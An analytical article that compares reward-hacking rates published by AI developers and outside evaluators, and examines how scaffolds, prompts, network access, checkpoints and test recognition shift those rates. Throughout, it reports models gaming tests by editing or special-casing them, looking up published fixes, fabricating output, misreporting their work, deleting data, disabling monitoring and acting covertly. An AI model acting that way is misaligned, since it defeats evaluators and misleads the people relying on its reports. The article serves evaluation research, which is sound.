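Read-only tests were a compromise. Models could still read them and solved the original tasks about as well as before, but Zhong and colleagues undid any edits before scoring. This worked especially well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by editing tests. On the conflicting tasks, more than 79% of successful cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder involved editing tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, which also included redefining comparisons so that any answer counted as correct, writing special cases for the tests, and making a function return different answers depending on how many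 times it had run.

Locking the tests doesn't prevent other methods of cheating, so it can lower one model's rate much more than another's. An outside evaluator who locks the tests and a developer who leaves them editable could disagree about which of two models cheats more, even if both measure accurately.

### When the answer is within reach

Many coding benchmarks use real bugs that programmers have already fixed. The evaluator gives the agent the code as it was before the fix, but the fix may still be on the public internet or in the repository's history, since resetting a repository to an earlier state doesn't delete the later versions.

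*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) measured the effect of removing that later history. It ran eight models in the same scaffold on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual, a version of SWE-bench that covers several programming languages. No model scored higher after the cleanup. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 percentage points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so the smaller drops could easily be due to chance.

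Cursor, which makes coding tools, tested the combined effect of removing history and restricting internet access. According to Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro at maximum effort fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor has an interest in the result because it promotes its own benchmark of non-public code, but the result also makes its own model look worse.

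These drops in score can understate or overstate the rate of reward hacking. Cursor's automated auditor found that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful runs, or about 55% of all runs. The score fell by only 14 points, so the model could apparently have solved many of those tasks without looking up the answer. A drop can overstate hacking when restricting the internet also removes documentation that an honest agent would use.

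The size of the drop also varies between tests of the same model. For Opus 4.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor measured drops of 1.6 to 5.1 points, depending on reasoning effort, when it closed both routes. *Claw-SWE-Bench* reported an 8.0-point drop from closing only one. The scaffolds and prompts differed, and chance may account for some of the gap.

#### Turning off the network

*Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) measured attempts directly. They ran three open models on the 300 SWE-bench Multilingual tasks, three times each, after deleting the later history. They varied only network access and the prompt, keeping the scaffold the same. Their originality prompt told the model to work from the supplied code and not to use published fixes, later versions or remembered solutions.

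Three model judges classified each run by majority vote. An attempt counted as successful if it gave the agent hidden information that helped it, even if the agent didn't solve the task. Each cell below gives the share of runs with any attempt, followed by the share with a successful one.

| Model | Ordinary prompt, network on | Ordinary prompt, network off | Originality prompt, network on |
|---|---|---|---|
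| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60.7% / 43.8% | 58.7% / 25.2% | 14.2% / 6.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 84.7% / 71.2% | 83.3% / 23.9% | 9.8% / 4.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 90.1% / 79.2% | 91.0% / 34.0% | 13.8% / 8.9% |

Turning off the network reduced the rate of successful attempts by 19 to 47 points but barely changed how often the models tried. As a result, an evaluator would report a large improvement by counting successes but almost none by counting attempts. With the originality prompt, turning off the network made little difference to either rate. The effect of a tool therefore depends on the prompt, so an evaluator can't correct for each separately and add the corrections together.

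Many attempts succeeded even without network access, probably because the judges also counted code that a model reconstructed from memorized training data, something tool restrictions cannot prevent.

The results were less consistent on DeepSWE, a benchmark of original tasks. With the ordinary prompt, models tried to find solutions in 55.5% to 89.1% of runs but succeeded much less often. Without network access, the success rate fell to zero for two models but rose from 17.4% to 24.0% for DeepSeek.

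#### Leaks from the scaffold and the test environment

The software around the model can also reveal the answer. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, found 60 training environments that returned some form of the reference answer to the model. Most leaks came through feedback, error messages or extra data attached to a tool's output. In one environment, every failed submission returned a list of the hidden tests and their results. Because these were training environments, the count doesn't show how common such leaks are in published evaluations. But an evaluation that passes raw feedback to the model can leak answers in the same way.

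Evaluators who use the same benchmark may also run copies that leak answers in different ways. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), explains that an agent with an unrestricted command line can find fixes in the repository's history and online. CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub in its own copy of the benchmark, but warned that the official copies in the testing framework it used might remain unpatched. Cursor used copies of SWE-bench that predated the benchmark's own repair. A developer and an outside evaluator could therefore both report results on "SWE-bench" even though only one had left the answers where the agent could find them.

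The problem also occurs outside programming. NIST cites a finding by Scale AI, another outside evaluator, that models looked up benchmark answers with their search tools. Their performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks. *Glasseek* (2026) found that some agents that search the web to answer difficult questions retrieved reference answers or records of how earlier agents had solved the same question.

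Some benchmarks address reward hacking in their scoring. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, scores a run as zero if the agent found the solution online. It also requires transcripts for all passing runs on its leaderboard. This keeps known hacks out of the scores but doesn't stop agents from attempting them.

### Do models stop searching once the leaks are closed?

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested eight models on 20 difficult tasks from three large software projects, running each model three times per task. Gui blocked the network, deleted the projects' later history and made the environment read-only. Nearly every model still looked for the answer, and on 18 of the 20 tasks, at least one model did so. Models usually tried to solve the problem honestly first and began searching when they got stuck.

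Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui tested separately as a baseline, made almost no such attempts. Gui found one suspicious pattern, in a build-system repair task, and thought it was probably ordinary engineering. Cursor found that the same model at maximum effort had looked up the published fix in 57% of its runs on SWE-bench Pro. The tasks, prompts and available answers all differed, and Gui accessed Opus through third-party cloud providers. But a model that rarely searches in a sealed environment may still search often in an open one.

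Gui reports which kinds of search each model tried on each task, not the share of runs with an attempt, so the results can't be compared directly with those of Ludwig and colleagues. Gui's definition is also debatable, because its most severe category includes looking through installed libraries and source files, which programmers often do for good reasons. The models couldn't edit files, which may have left them with little to do except look around.

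The definitions also differ on fixes that a model reproduces from memory. Gui counts these as honest work, while Ludwig and colleagues count them as exploits. In one of Gui's runs, GLM-5.3-Flash remembered how the published code looked and tried to download it. After every attempt failed, it worked out the repair by analysing the code. An evaluator could classify that run as an attempted hack or an honest solution, depending on its rules.

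Gui thinks the models learned to search for answers because their training environments leaked them. The 60 leaking environments in *Avalon-M1* make this plausible, but Gui didn't test how training affects the behaviour. If Gui is right, improving an evaluation's security would stop hacks from succeeding, but models would keep attempting them at least until developers also fixed the training environments.

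### How much does a prompt help?

METR added different instructions to the prompt for one RE-Bench task, in which o3 had to speed up a training script, and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack had almost no effect, and o3 still planned to hack in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 planned a hack in 14 of 20 runs (70%, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 85%).

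METR checked only whether o3's first response contained a plan to hack, so these figures may differ from the rates for complete runs. OpenAI's usage filter also blocked some prompts, and METR reran them. If the filter was more likely to block runs in which o3 was planning a hack, the figures are too low.

When the software engineer later repeated this task, a warning about disqualification sharply reduced o3's hacking. Threats may therefore work better than METR's polite requests, though the engineer's different setup could also explain the difference.

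Wording had a much larger effect in ImpossibleBench, which tested four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. All four told the model not to modify the tests. The loosest also told it to pass every test, while the strictest told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, and not to tailor its code to pass. Across these prompts, GPT-5's cheating rate ranged from 92% down to 1%, and o3's from more than 85% down to 33%. Performance on the original problems didn't change significantly.

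A similar change in prompt wording reduced cheating much less on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5 cheated on 66% of tasks with a looser prompt and 54% with the strict one, while Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell from 55% to 50%. An evaluator who extrapolated from short contest problems would have badly overestimated the prompt's effect on work in a large repository.

Ludwig and colleagues' originality prompt did work well on repository tasks, reducing attempts to between 9% and 14% on SWE-bench Multilingual. These low rates are less certain than the high ones. On Qwen's runs, human reviewers agreed with 93% to 95% of the judges' verdicts under the ordinary prompt with the network on, but with only 77% to 89% under the originality prompt. That much disagreement could considerably change a measured rate of about 14%.

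BAITBENCH's results were more discouraging. In half of the runs, Prasad and colleagues added a rule warning against several kinds of shortcut, including the planted ones. The rule lowered the average hacking rate by only 6.2 points, from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the improvement came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24.4 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell by 8.9 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3. The rates for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek have a margin of error of about 10 points under each prompt, so the size of DeepSeek's rise is uncertain.

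Naming the forbidden shortcut in a prompt isn't enough to prevent it. The originality prompt and BAITBENCH's rule both named one, but the results were very different, possibly because looking up a published fix is a distinct action that a model can easily avoid, whereas a BAITBENCH agent can end up taking a shortcut through ordinary attempts to improve its score. The experiments also used different models, which may matter just as much.

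Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found similar variation within a single suite. When they told models not to use the specific exploit in each of their eight settings, the overall rate fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had rarely cheated before. Cheating almost disappeared in a sales task but fell only modestly in the coding tasks. They note that such precise warnings would be hard to write in real use, because nobody knows every exploit in advance.

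They also told models they were allowed to skip or abandon an impossible task. This strongly reduced cheating by models from OpenAI and xAI, but either had no effect on the other models or slightly increased their cheating. In ImpossibleBench, the option to report a flawed task produced much the same split between developers.

Prompts can also raise the rate. Jain reports that models attempted more hacks when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. An evaluator might add such an instruction to prevent agents from giving up early, or a scaffold's standing prompt might already include it. Two evaluators who publish only their task descriptions could therefore have given the model quite different incentives.

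### Does a larger budget lead to more cheating?

More reasoning could lower the rate by giving a model that would cheat on impulse a chance to reconsider, or raise it by helping a model that cheats deliberately find a way to do so.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested six models with low and high reasoning budgets. All six cheated more with the high budget, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. OpenAI's models showed the largest increases. The low and high budgets were 2,480 and 16,000 tokens for the two Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the developers' own low and high settings for Gemini 3 Pro and the OpenAI models.

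Every model cheated less with more reasoning in at least one setting. In the sales task, extra reasoning reduced cheating by the Claude models but increased it for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all settings, the Claude models cheated most, or tied for most, with reasoning switched off. So the effect of raising the reasoning budget may depend on how large it was to begin with.

Cursor's results also suggest a weak increase with effort, though they measure how much scores fell in the stricter setup, not how often models cheated. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 lost between 3.8 and 5.2 points at the three lowest effort settings, but 8.2 and 9.1 points at the two highest. GPT-5.5 lost 1.1 points at medium effort, 2.6 at high and 3.4 at the highest setting. Opus 4.6 lost less than a point at either setting Cursor tested.

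Allowing more attempts, another kind of budget, also slightly increased cheating in ImpossibleBench. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models become more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail. Gui similarly observed that models tend to start searching for the answer once they are stuck. If so, a tight limit could end some runs before any hacking begins.

Time limits can also distort comparisons between scaffolds. *Benchmarks as Software* found that replacing Codex with Terminus-2, a command-line scaffold, lowered an OpenAI model's accuracy by up to 29.9 points on a repaired version of Terminal-Bench. Raising the budget for each task closed the gap. This result concerns accuracy, but time limits could also affect hacking rates, since a slower scaffold may run out of time before the model solves the task or takes a shortcut.

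## How much of the gap do these conditions explain in the cases on record?

No developer and outside evaluator appear to have published reward hacking rates for the same model on the same tasks, so nobody can yet say what percentage of the gap comes from checkpoints, testing time or scaffolds. But an old checkpoint explains little or nothing of the cheating METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside tests of GPT-5 after its release, which involved no early checkpoint, produced rates from under 1% to 92%, apparently because the tasks and prompts differed so much.

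### o3 and GPT-5

The "roughly 1%" in OpenAI's o3 card is METR's result, reported by OpenAI in its own words. The text of the card gives no reward hacking rate of OpenAI's own. The closest it comes is a remark about SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs whose solutions may be online. OpenAI inspected runs by hand and concluded that its models did not use web browsing to look for solutions to specific tasks, but it doesn't say how many runs it inspected. On some other benchmarks with answers online, it published only results from runs without browsing.

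This does not contradict METR's findings, because the hacks METR found in o3 mostly involved tampering with timers and scoring code, and a search for looked-up answers would have missed them. OpenAI researchers later wrote that successful hacking in o3's training tasks had stayed very low, but they gave no number to compare with METR's.

The two o3 figures that differ, roughly 1% in April 2025 and 3.9% in the June table, both come from METR's testing, so a difference between testing by the developer and by outside evaluators can't explain the gap.

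Apollo's deception tests are a clearer example of one model with two published figures. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports an average covert action rate of 5.12% for o3 and 2.46% for GPT-5 across 24 test environments. Both rates are slightly lower than those in OpenAI's card because Apollo had tightened its definition of a covert action in one environment.

Apollo Research also tested a "helpful-only" version of GPT-5, trained to comply with requests the released model would refuse. It acted covertly 28.36% of the time, more than 11 times as often as ordinary GPT-5. So the version can matter a great deal when the difference in training is large, but a late pre-release checkpoint should be much closer to the released model than a helpful-only version is.

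### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had the final checkpoint of Sol and still detected a higher cheating rate than in any public model it had run on ReAct, though it published no percentage. When METR discarded the cheating runs instead of scoring them as failures, it had no data left for several informative long tasks, which means Sol had cheated in every run METR was using for those tasks. The resulting estimated time horizon was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

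The scaffold alone can't explain Sol's position either, because METR compared Sol with other models on the same scaffold. ReAct might increase cheating more in Sol than in other models, but METR has not published the comparison that would show this.

OpenAI measured Sol's misbehaviour itself, using a method it calls deployment simulation. OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier model, replaces the last response with one written by the new model, and uses an automated judge to classify the result. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Sol misrepresented how much work it had completed about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 in simulated ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI considered the difference unlikely to be noise, though it used a lenient significance threshold and did not correct for testing many behaviours at once.

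In simulated coding work by OpenAI's own staff, by contrast, Sol took "severity level 3" actions more often than GPT-5.5. These are actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling monitoring systems. Transformer took a value of 0.00251, or about 1 in 400 tasks, from the longest bar in OpenAI's chart. Monitoring of Sol's real use inside the company showed an increase of similar size over GPT-5.5.

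AISI produced a third result. In its cybersecurity tests, Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples and GPT-5.5 in 15%.

| | METR | AISI | OpenAI, internal coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of Sol | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | Early access, version not specified | Sol, continuing sessions begun by GPT-5.5 or a pre-final Sol |
| Tasks | Software tasks with a score | Cybersecurity tasks | Employees' real coding work |
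| Scaffold | ReAct | – | Simulated tools, based on Codex sessions |
| What counts | Exploiting bugs or using forbidden strategies | Attempted cheating | Actions a user would strongly object to |
| Reasoning traces | Available | Available | Read by the monitor |
| Result | Highest of any public model on ReAct | 12% | About 0.25% |

AISI's percentage is about 48 times OpenAI's, probably mostly because the two organisations counted different things. Copying a hidden answer in a test might not qualify as a severity 3 action, while deleting somebody's files would qualify even if it didn't raise the model's score. OpenAI says it also saw Sol cheat on tasks and fabricate research results, but gives no separate rate for either.

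The units may differ too. Transformer describes OpenAI's figure as a share of tasks, but OpenAI's monitor classified only the final turn of each simulated session. If turns were independent, a 0.25% chance per turn would give about a 2.5% chance over a ten-turn session.

A scaffold effect as large as the one in BAITBENCH would be far too small to close this gap. If the scaffold changed the odds by the same factor here, a rate of 0.25% would rise only to about 0.4%, even using the upper estimate for GPT-5.4.

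#### Why the comparisons with GPT-5.5 disagree

METR's result suggests that Sol cheats more than its predecessors, and OpenAI agrees. OpenAI believes the cause may be training that made Sol better at following instructions and more persistent, so that it keeps pursuing a task after the permitted routes have failed. OpenAI also noticed more of this behaviour when standing prompts stressed persistence. The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI doesn't describe an experiment in which it varied the training and measured cheating.

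AISI's figures differ slightly in the opposite direction, perhaps only by chance. OpenAI's summary of AISI's work doesn't give the number of samples. If AISI ran 475 samples per model, as it did for GPT-5.4, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 7 points lower for Sol to 1 point higher.

AISI could also read Sol's full reasoning but not GPT-5.5's. If it used the reasoning to identify attempts, it may have missed more of GPT-5.5's, and the real difference would then be larger than 3 points. METR's earlier work suggested that reasoning traces add little when the hack shows up in the code, but they may add more for Sol. In another AISI test, which set impossibly high targets for machine learning tasks, Sol often called its own strategy cheating in its reasoning, then played it down or left it out in its report to the user. AISI also found that monitors limited to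 Sol's actions were much less reliable than ones that could read its reasoning. An evaluator without the traces might therefore have reported a much lower rate for the same runs.

METR and AISI, both outside evaluators, may disagree about whether Sol cheats more than GPT-5.5. METR doesn't name the models in its comparison, but if GPT-5.5 was among them, differences between developers' and outsiders' testing can't explain the disagreement. Cybersecurity tasks and long software tasks may offer different opportunities to cheat.

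When OpenAI used its simulation method to reproduce GPT-5.5's behaviour in ChatGPT, the simulated rate of a misbehaviour typically differed from the real one by a factor of 1.5. The coding simulation also has to generate the responses of files and servers. A judge model comparing simulated sessions with real ones mistook the simulated one for the real one 42% of the time. That is close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell them apart, but it doesn't show that the simulation reproduces rare misbehaviour accurately.

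### Claude models

Outsiders can't reproduce the tests behind some of Anthropic's own figures for Claude. Anthropic has published rates at which Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 models exploited flaws in realistic coding environments, but Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that it gave few details and did not release the test suite. Outsiders therefore can't fully list the differences in tasks, tool setup and detector between these tests and outside ones, let alone measure them.

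The few available comparisons suggest that developers don't always present their models more favourably than outside evaluators do. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Sonnet 3.7 sometimes wrote code that special-cased the tests, and said this was at least partly because training had rewarded it. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 on their own suite, these two models cheated least, though they still cheated sometimes. In one run, the article that Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise was missing. The model read the scoring file, found that the scorer checked only the format, and made up a summary.

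In BAITBENCH, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest reward hacking rate of the seven agents, 76.1%. But the two studies tested different Claude models: BAITBENCH tested Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, released in 2026, while the specification gaming study, although it appeared in May 2026, tested models from 2025. Newer Claude models may cheat more than older ones, or BAITBENCH's tasks may be unusually likely to lead Claude models to cheat. The published results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

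Opus 4.6's lead within BAITBENCH is also uncertain, because its rate of 76.1% has a margin of error of 5.9 points and Sonnet 4.6 is close behind at 69.4%, with a margin of 6.5. The 76.1% can't be used to check any of Anthropic's figures, because BAITBENCH used none of Anthropic's tasks. Anthropic has itself published at least one case of this kind, in a March 2026 post about Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark. Prasad and colleagues cite the post as an example of a model locating encrypted answers.

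### Which conditions have the largest effects?

BAITBENCH can serve as a control for the checkpoint explanation because every agent ran a model that was already available. It also varied several conditions within one study.

| What varied | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task family | 16.3% (no-signal) | 82.5% (entity-overlap) | 66.2 points |
| Agent | 20.8% (Kimi K2.5) | 76.1% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 55.3 points |
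| Dataset size | 47.9% (100,000 rows) | 70.7% (100 rows) | 22.8 points |
| Prompt | 54.0% (rule against shortcuts) | 60.2% (no rule) | 6.2 points |
| Scaffold, GPT-5.4 | 50.9% (Codex) | 58.0% (OpenCode) | 4.7 points, balanced |
| Scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.0% (OpenCode) | 71.1% (Claude Code) | 4.2 points, balanced |

The mix of tasks alone could produce a large gap between two evaluators' results. An evaluator that left out the no-signal task family would report an average of 77.5% instead of 57.1%. That difference of about 20 points is more than four times either scaffold estimate.

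The table overstates how much the models differ. Leaving out runs with no logged experiments, which mainly affects Kimi K2.5, narrows the range of the agents' rates to 46.8% to 76.5%, or about 30 points. The agents also used different native scaffolds, so some of that spread may reflect the scaffolds rather than the models. Comparing the highest and lowest of seven agents also tends to give a wider spread than comparing two prompts.

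The prompt had a small effect on average but a much larger one on some individual models, and prompt wording affected GPT-5 far more on ImpossibleBench's contest problems. The effect sizes in the table are therefore specific to these tasks and prompts, and evaluators can't use them as standard corrections.

The choice of judge made little difference to BAITBENCH's overall reward hacking rate, but a large difference where hacking was uncommon. On the no-signal task, one judge classed 11.7% of runs as reward hacking and the other classed 21.0%, based on the same evidence. Two evaluators using those judges would publish rates that differ by a factor of almost two for the same runs.

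Differences in reasoning effort can also make a developer's figure differ from an outside evaluator's. For its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings available to users, to reflect most real use, and capability tests at the highest. Most of the cheating METR finds is in capability tests. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a weak increase in cheating with reasoning effort, so running safety tests at low settings would tend to make OpenAI's safety figures lower than an outside evaluator's, but probably explains only a small part of a large gap.

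Testing time is missing from this comparison because nobody appears to have measured its effect separately.

### Why BAITBENCH's ranking may not hold elsewhere

Preliminary trials by Prasad and colleagues show how much an agent's behaviour depends on the task. They first gave Claude Code, Codex and three other agents an open-ended project to improve the training of a small language model. None clearly cheated, even when the researchers said that funding depended on the results or set targets the agents could not reach. Prasad and colleagues think the project's clear instructions and enforced experimental routine helped prevent cheating, and that its open-endedness let agents keep making small legitimate changes.

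They then used PostTrainBench, where an agent improves an existing language model's score on a benchmark. Under the original rules, they recorded no cheating in four trials with Claude as the agent. After they removed four rules against specific cheats, such as training on the test data, the agent cheated in four of five trials. The trials also differed in length and in the model being trained, so the exact effect of removing the rules is uncertain. Still, the trials show that a Claude agent can appear honest on one research task and cheat repeatedly on a similar one.

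BAITBENCH's broad definition also affects the ranking. A capable agent that optimises thoroughly might find the planted pattern more often than a weaker one, and so score worse without being any more willing to break a rule.

On the no-signal task, by contrast, BAITBENCH's definition is narrower than METR's in one respect. The instructions allowed agents to use the test labels only through the scoring program, but agents often read them to compare models or choose between combinations of models. The judges did not count this as reward hacking if the submitted program contained no trace of the labels and performed near chance on new data. METR counts it as cheating to improve a result through a strategy the task forbids, so it might have counted some of these runs. If so, BAITBENCH's lowest rate would have been higher, and agents that often read the labels would have moved up the ranking.

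The specification gaming study's average is a different kind of measure from the share of runs that were hacks. In one of its eight settings, a customer service agent must send every customer a link for rating the conversation. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues take the rate at which the model withholds the link from hostile customers and subtract the rate for friendly ones. A model that withheld it from 30% of hostile and 10% of friendly customers would score 20%, but that 20% doesn't correspond to any identifiable set of runs. The models also rank differently from one setting to another, so a different choice of settings could have produced a different overall ranking.

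### Do developers train against their own tests?

A developer's rate could be low because the developer trained the model on tasks similar to its own tests. The model would then behave well on those tests but still cheat on an outsider's. This would be a weakness in the developer's figure, and matching scaffolds or budgets would not remove it.

Some of OpenAI's results for Sol are roughly what a developer would see if it fixed the problems it knew about. OpenAI trained the model not to overwrite users' changes and then evaluated it on that same behaviour. In simulated ChatGPT conversations, it found no sign of "calculator hacking", an unwanted habit it had first noticed in GPT-5.1, while serious misbehaviour in coding sessions increased. But training for good behaviour is different from training on the test itself, and OpenAI's card gives no evidence that it did the latter.

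The coding figures are also hard to reconcile with a model trained to look good on its developer's tests, because OpenAI reported that Sol behaved worse than GPT-5.5 both in simulation and in internal use. METR was reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had detected this openly bad behaviour and that OpenAI had avoided penalising the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. METR would be more worried if a future model showed much less bad behaviour, since that model might have learned to evade the monitors. METR thinks an evaluator who only tests a finished model before release can't rule this out.

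Training against internal tests is therefore a weak explanation of the gap for Sol. It could still explain the gap for other models, especially when the developer keeps its test suite private and publishes a low rate.

### Do models behave differently when they recognise a test?

Recognising a test could just as easily raise a model's reward hacking rate as lower it. People usually worry that the model will behave better, which would make evaluators' figures too low. But a model that believes it is in an artificial exercise may see no harm in exploiting the scorer, which would make the figures too high. OpenAI similarly notes in Sol's card that careless behaviour may result from a model's mistaken belief that it is in a toy environment.

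Sol's ability to recognise tests could help explain why it cheated so much in METR's tasks but misbehaved seriously in only about 0.25% of OpenAI's simulated coding work. OpenAI found almost no reasoning about grading or monitoring in its deployment simulations, but considerably more in some artificial tests, particularly coding tasks that could not be solved. METR also observed Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. However, OpenAI's and METR's tasks differ in so many other ways that these findings do not show what Sol would have done if it had not recognised the tests.

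A model that mentions being tested may still not adjust its behaviour correctly. In one of Apollo's tests of Sol, the model was completely wrong about the purpose of the evaluation in about 70% of samples. Across Apollo's work, Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. If recognising tests were the main cause of cheating, and these remarks measured recognition well, Sol should presumably cheat less than GPT-5.5. But a model may recognise a test without writing this down, so the lower rate is not strong evidence.

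Apollo Research's results with GPT-5 are also a reason for caution. Apollo found a correlation between the model's awareness of being evaluated and its honesty, but no longer regards it as clear evidence that GPT-5 was honest because it recognised the test. The type of scenario might affect both awareness and honesty.

Differences in tasks and definitions are the best supported of these explanations, since they produce large changes even in studies by a single team. Models' ability to recognize when they are being tested probably affects some results, but it is unknown whether this raises or lowers reward hacking rates, or by how much.

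### What would a real difference be?

If a developer and an outside evaluator both test the final version of a model, any gap between their reported rates must come from the test conditions, how each counts reward hacks, or chance. Differences in the model itself can contribute only when they test different versions, as when the outside evaluator has an early checkpoint.

Even then, it may be impossible to say what share of the gap each condition explains. For example, Ludwig and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Flash successfully exploited hidden information in 43.8% of runs with their ordinary prompt and the network on, and in about 6% with the originality prompt and the network off. If an outside evaluator used the first setup and a developer used the second, their reported rates would differ by roughly 38 points.

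Suppose the outsider adopts the developer's conditions one at a time:

- Turning off the network first lowers the rate from 43.8% to 25.2%, and changing the prompt then lowers it to about 6%. Each condition seems to explain about half of the gap.
- Changing the prompt first lowers the rate from 43.8% to 6.0%, and turning off the network then changes almost nothing. The prompt seems to explain nearly all of it.

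Both calculations are correct. The network matters a lot under one prompt and hardly at all under the other, so its share of the gap depends on which change is made first. An evaluator could average over both orders, but the average would apply only to these two setups.

Comparisons between models have the same problem. In BAITBENCH, GPT-5.4 hacked more often than DeepSeek V4 Pro when the prompt had no rule against shortcuts (62.2% to 51.1%), but less often when it had one (37.8% to 59.4%). Chance could account for the first difference but not the second. Calling either model more prone to reward hacking without specifying the prompt would be misleading. The claim would be much stronger if one model hacked more in most of the setups where people would use it.

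The more useful of two published rates is therefore the one whose test is more like the intended use. For a company that wants an agent to raise a visible score overnight, with nobody watching, METR's tasks are more informative. For a programmer who reads each change before accepting it, OpenAI's simulated coding sessions are probably closer, although OpenAI warns that its employees' use differs from the public's.

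## What comparison would separate testing conditions from real differences in behaviour?

An evaluator could run an early checkpoint and the released model under every combination of the other conditions, using the same tasks and detector. Most published comparisons change several conditions at once, so they can't show which one changed the reward hacking rate. Testing time needs a different method, because an evaluator who has finished a long evaluation already knows what to look for and can't repeat it in less time without that knowledge.

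### Testing every combination

The experiment uses a *crossed*, or *factorial*, design with three conditions. The model is an early checkpoint or the released version, the scaffold is bare or native, and the agent can or cannot read the scoring code. The reward hacking rates below are invented.

| Checkpoint | Scoring code | Bare scaffold | Native scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Hidden | 4% | 6% |
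| Early | Visible | 20% | 22% |
| Released | Hidden | 2% | 4% |
| Released | Visible | 8% | 10% |

A *main effect* is the average change in the rate when one condition changes and the others stay the same. The native scaffold adds 2 points in every row, so its main effect is 2 points. Visible scoring code adds 16 points for the early checkpoint and 6 for the released model, an average of 11. The released model cheats less than the early checkpoint, by 2 points when the code is hidden and 12 when it is visible, an average of 7.

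An *interaction* means that the effect of one condition depends on another. Here, visible code raises the reward hacking rate by 10 points more for the early checkpoint than for the released model, so the average increase of 11 points describes neither version well. Part of this difference arises because a rate that starts at 4% cannot fall by 12 points. In every setup, the released model's rate is between 40% and 67% of the early checkpoint's.

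Suppose an outside evaluator tests the early checkpoint in the bare scaffold with visible scoring code and reports a rate of 20%. The developer tests the released model in its native scaffold with hidden scoring code and reports 4%. The 16-point gap is the sum of the three main effects: the newer model lowers the rate by 7 points, hiding the code lowers it by 11, and the native scaffold raises it by 2. But many other combinations would produce the same gap, including one where the checkpoint or the scoring code accounts for all of it. Readers couldn't tell from the two published rates which combination is right, or that the native scaffold raised the rate.

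Researchers have used crossed designs to study other behaviour. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) tested each of two models with two methods of repairing code for specialised chips. The better method led by 22.2 points with one model and 18.5 with the other, so its advantage hardly depended on the model.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found much larger interactions. It tested six models on four safety benchmarks, with a direct prompt and in three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 responses. On average, a ReAct scaffold lowered the safety score by 0.8 points, while a "map-reduce" scaffold, which splits a question into parts for separate workers, lowered it by 7.3. On questions that test whether a model gives in to a user's opinion, the map-reduce scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, opposite changes that an average over models would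 mostly hide.

The study measured properties such as bias and truthfulness, not reward hacking. Its ReAct result is also weak evidence about long agent runs, since the model called a tool in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs. A scaffold can also change the task itself. The study's map-reduce scaffold usually dropped the multiple-choice options before passing the question to its workers. An evaluator who compares scaffolds should therefore check that the agent receives the same task in each one.

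### Keeping everything else the same

Every scaffold in the experiment has to run on every task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) explains that an evaluator who uses a scaffold on only one suite can't distinguish the scaffold's general effect from its effect on that suite. METR's o3 rates on RE-Bench and HCAST have this problem.

A native scaffold may also call more than one model. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) found that Codex's command-line version routes work to four models, while a minimal research scaffold uses one. The evaluator would need to make sure that the early checkpoint does the work in both scaffolds. The hosting service matters too, since *HEPTABench* (2026) notes that providers advertising the same model may handle context or add instructions differently.

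*An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) crossed six factors in 144 runs. One factor was the agent, either Codex or Claude Code. Because these products normally run their own developers' models, a difference between them could come from the scaffold or the model. The paper avoids this problem by analysing the other factors' effects separately for each agent. Prasad and colleagues came closer to isolating the scaffold's effect by moving two models into a shared scaffold, but they didn't vary the checkpoint.

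The same detector may not be equally accurate in all eight combinations, since a native scaffold's transcripts may be harder to read. People should check a random sample from each combination, including unflagged runs, without knowing which combination a run came from. They should also record attempted and successful hacks separately, since hiding the scoring code may reduce only the successes.

### Shortening a long evaluation after the fact

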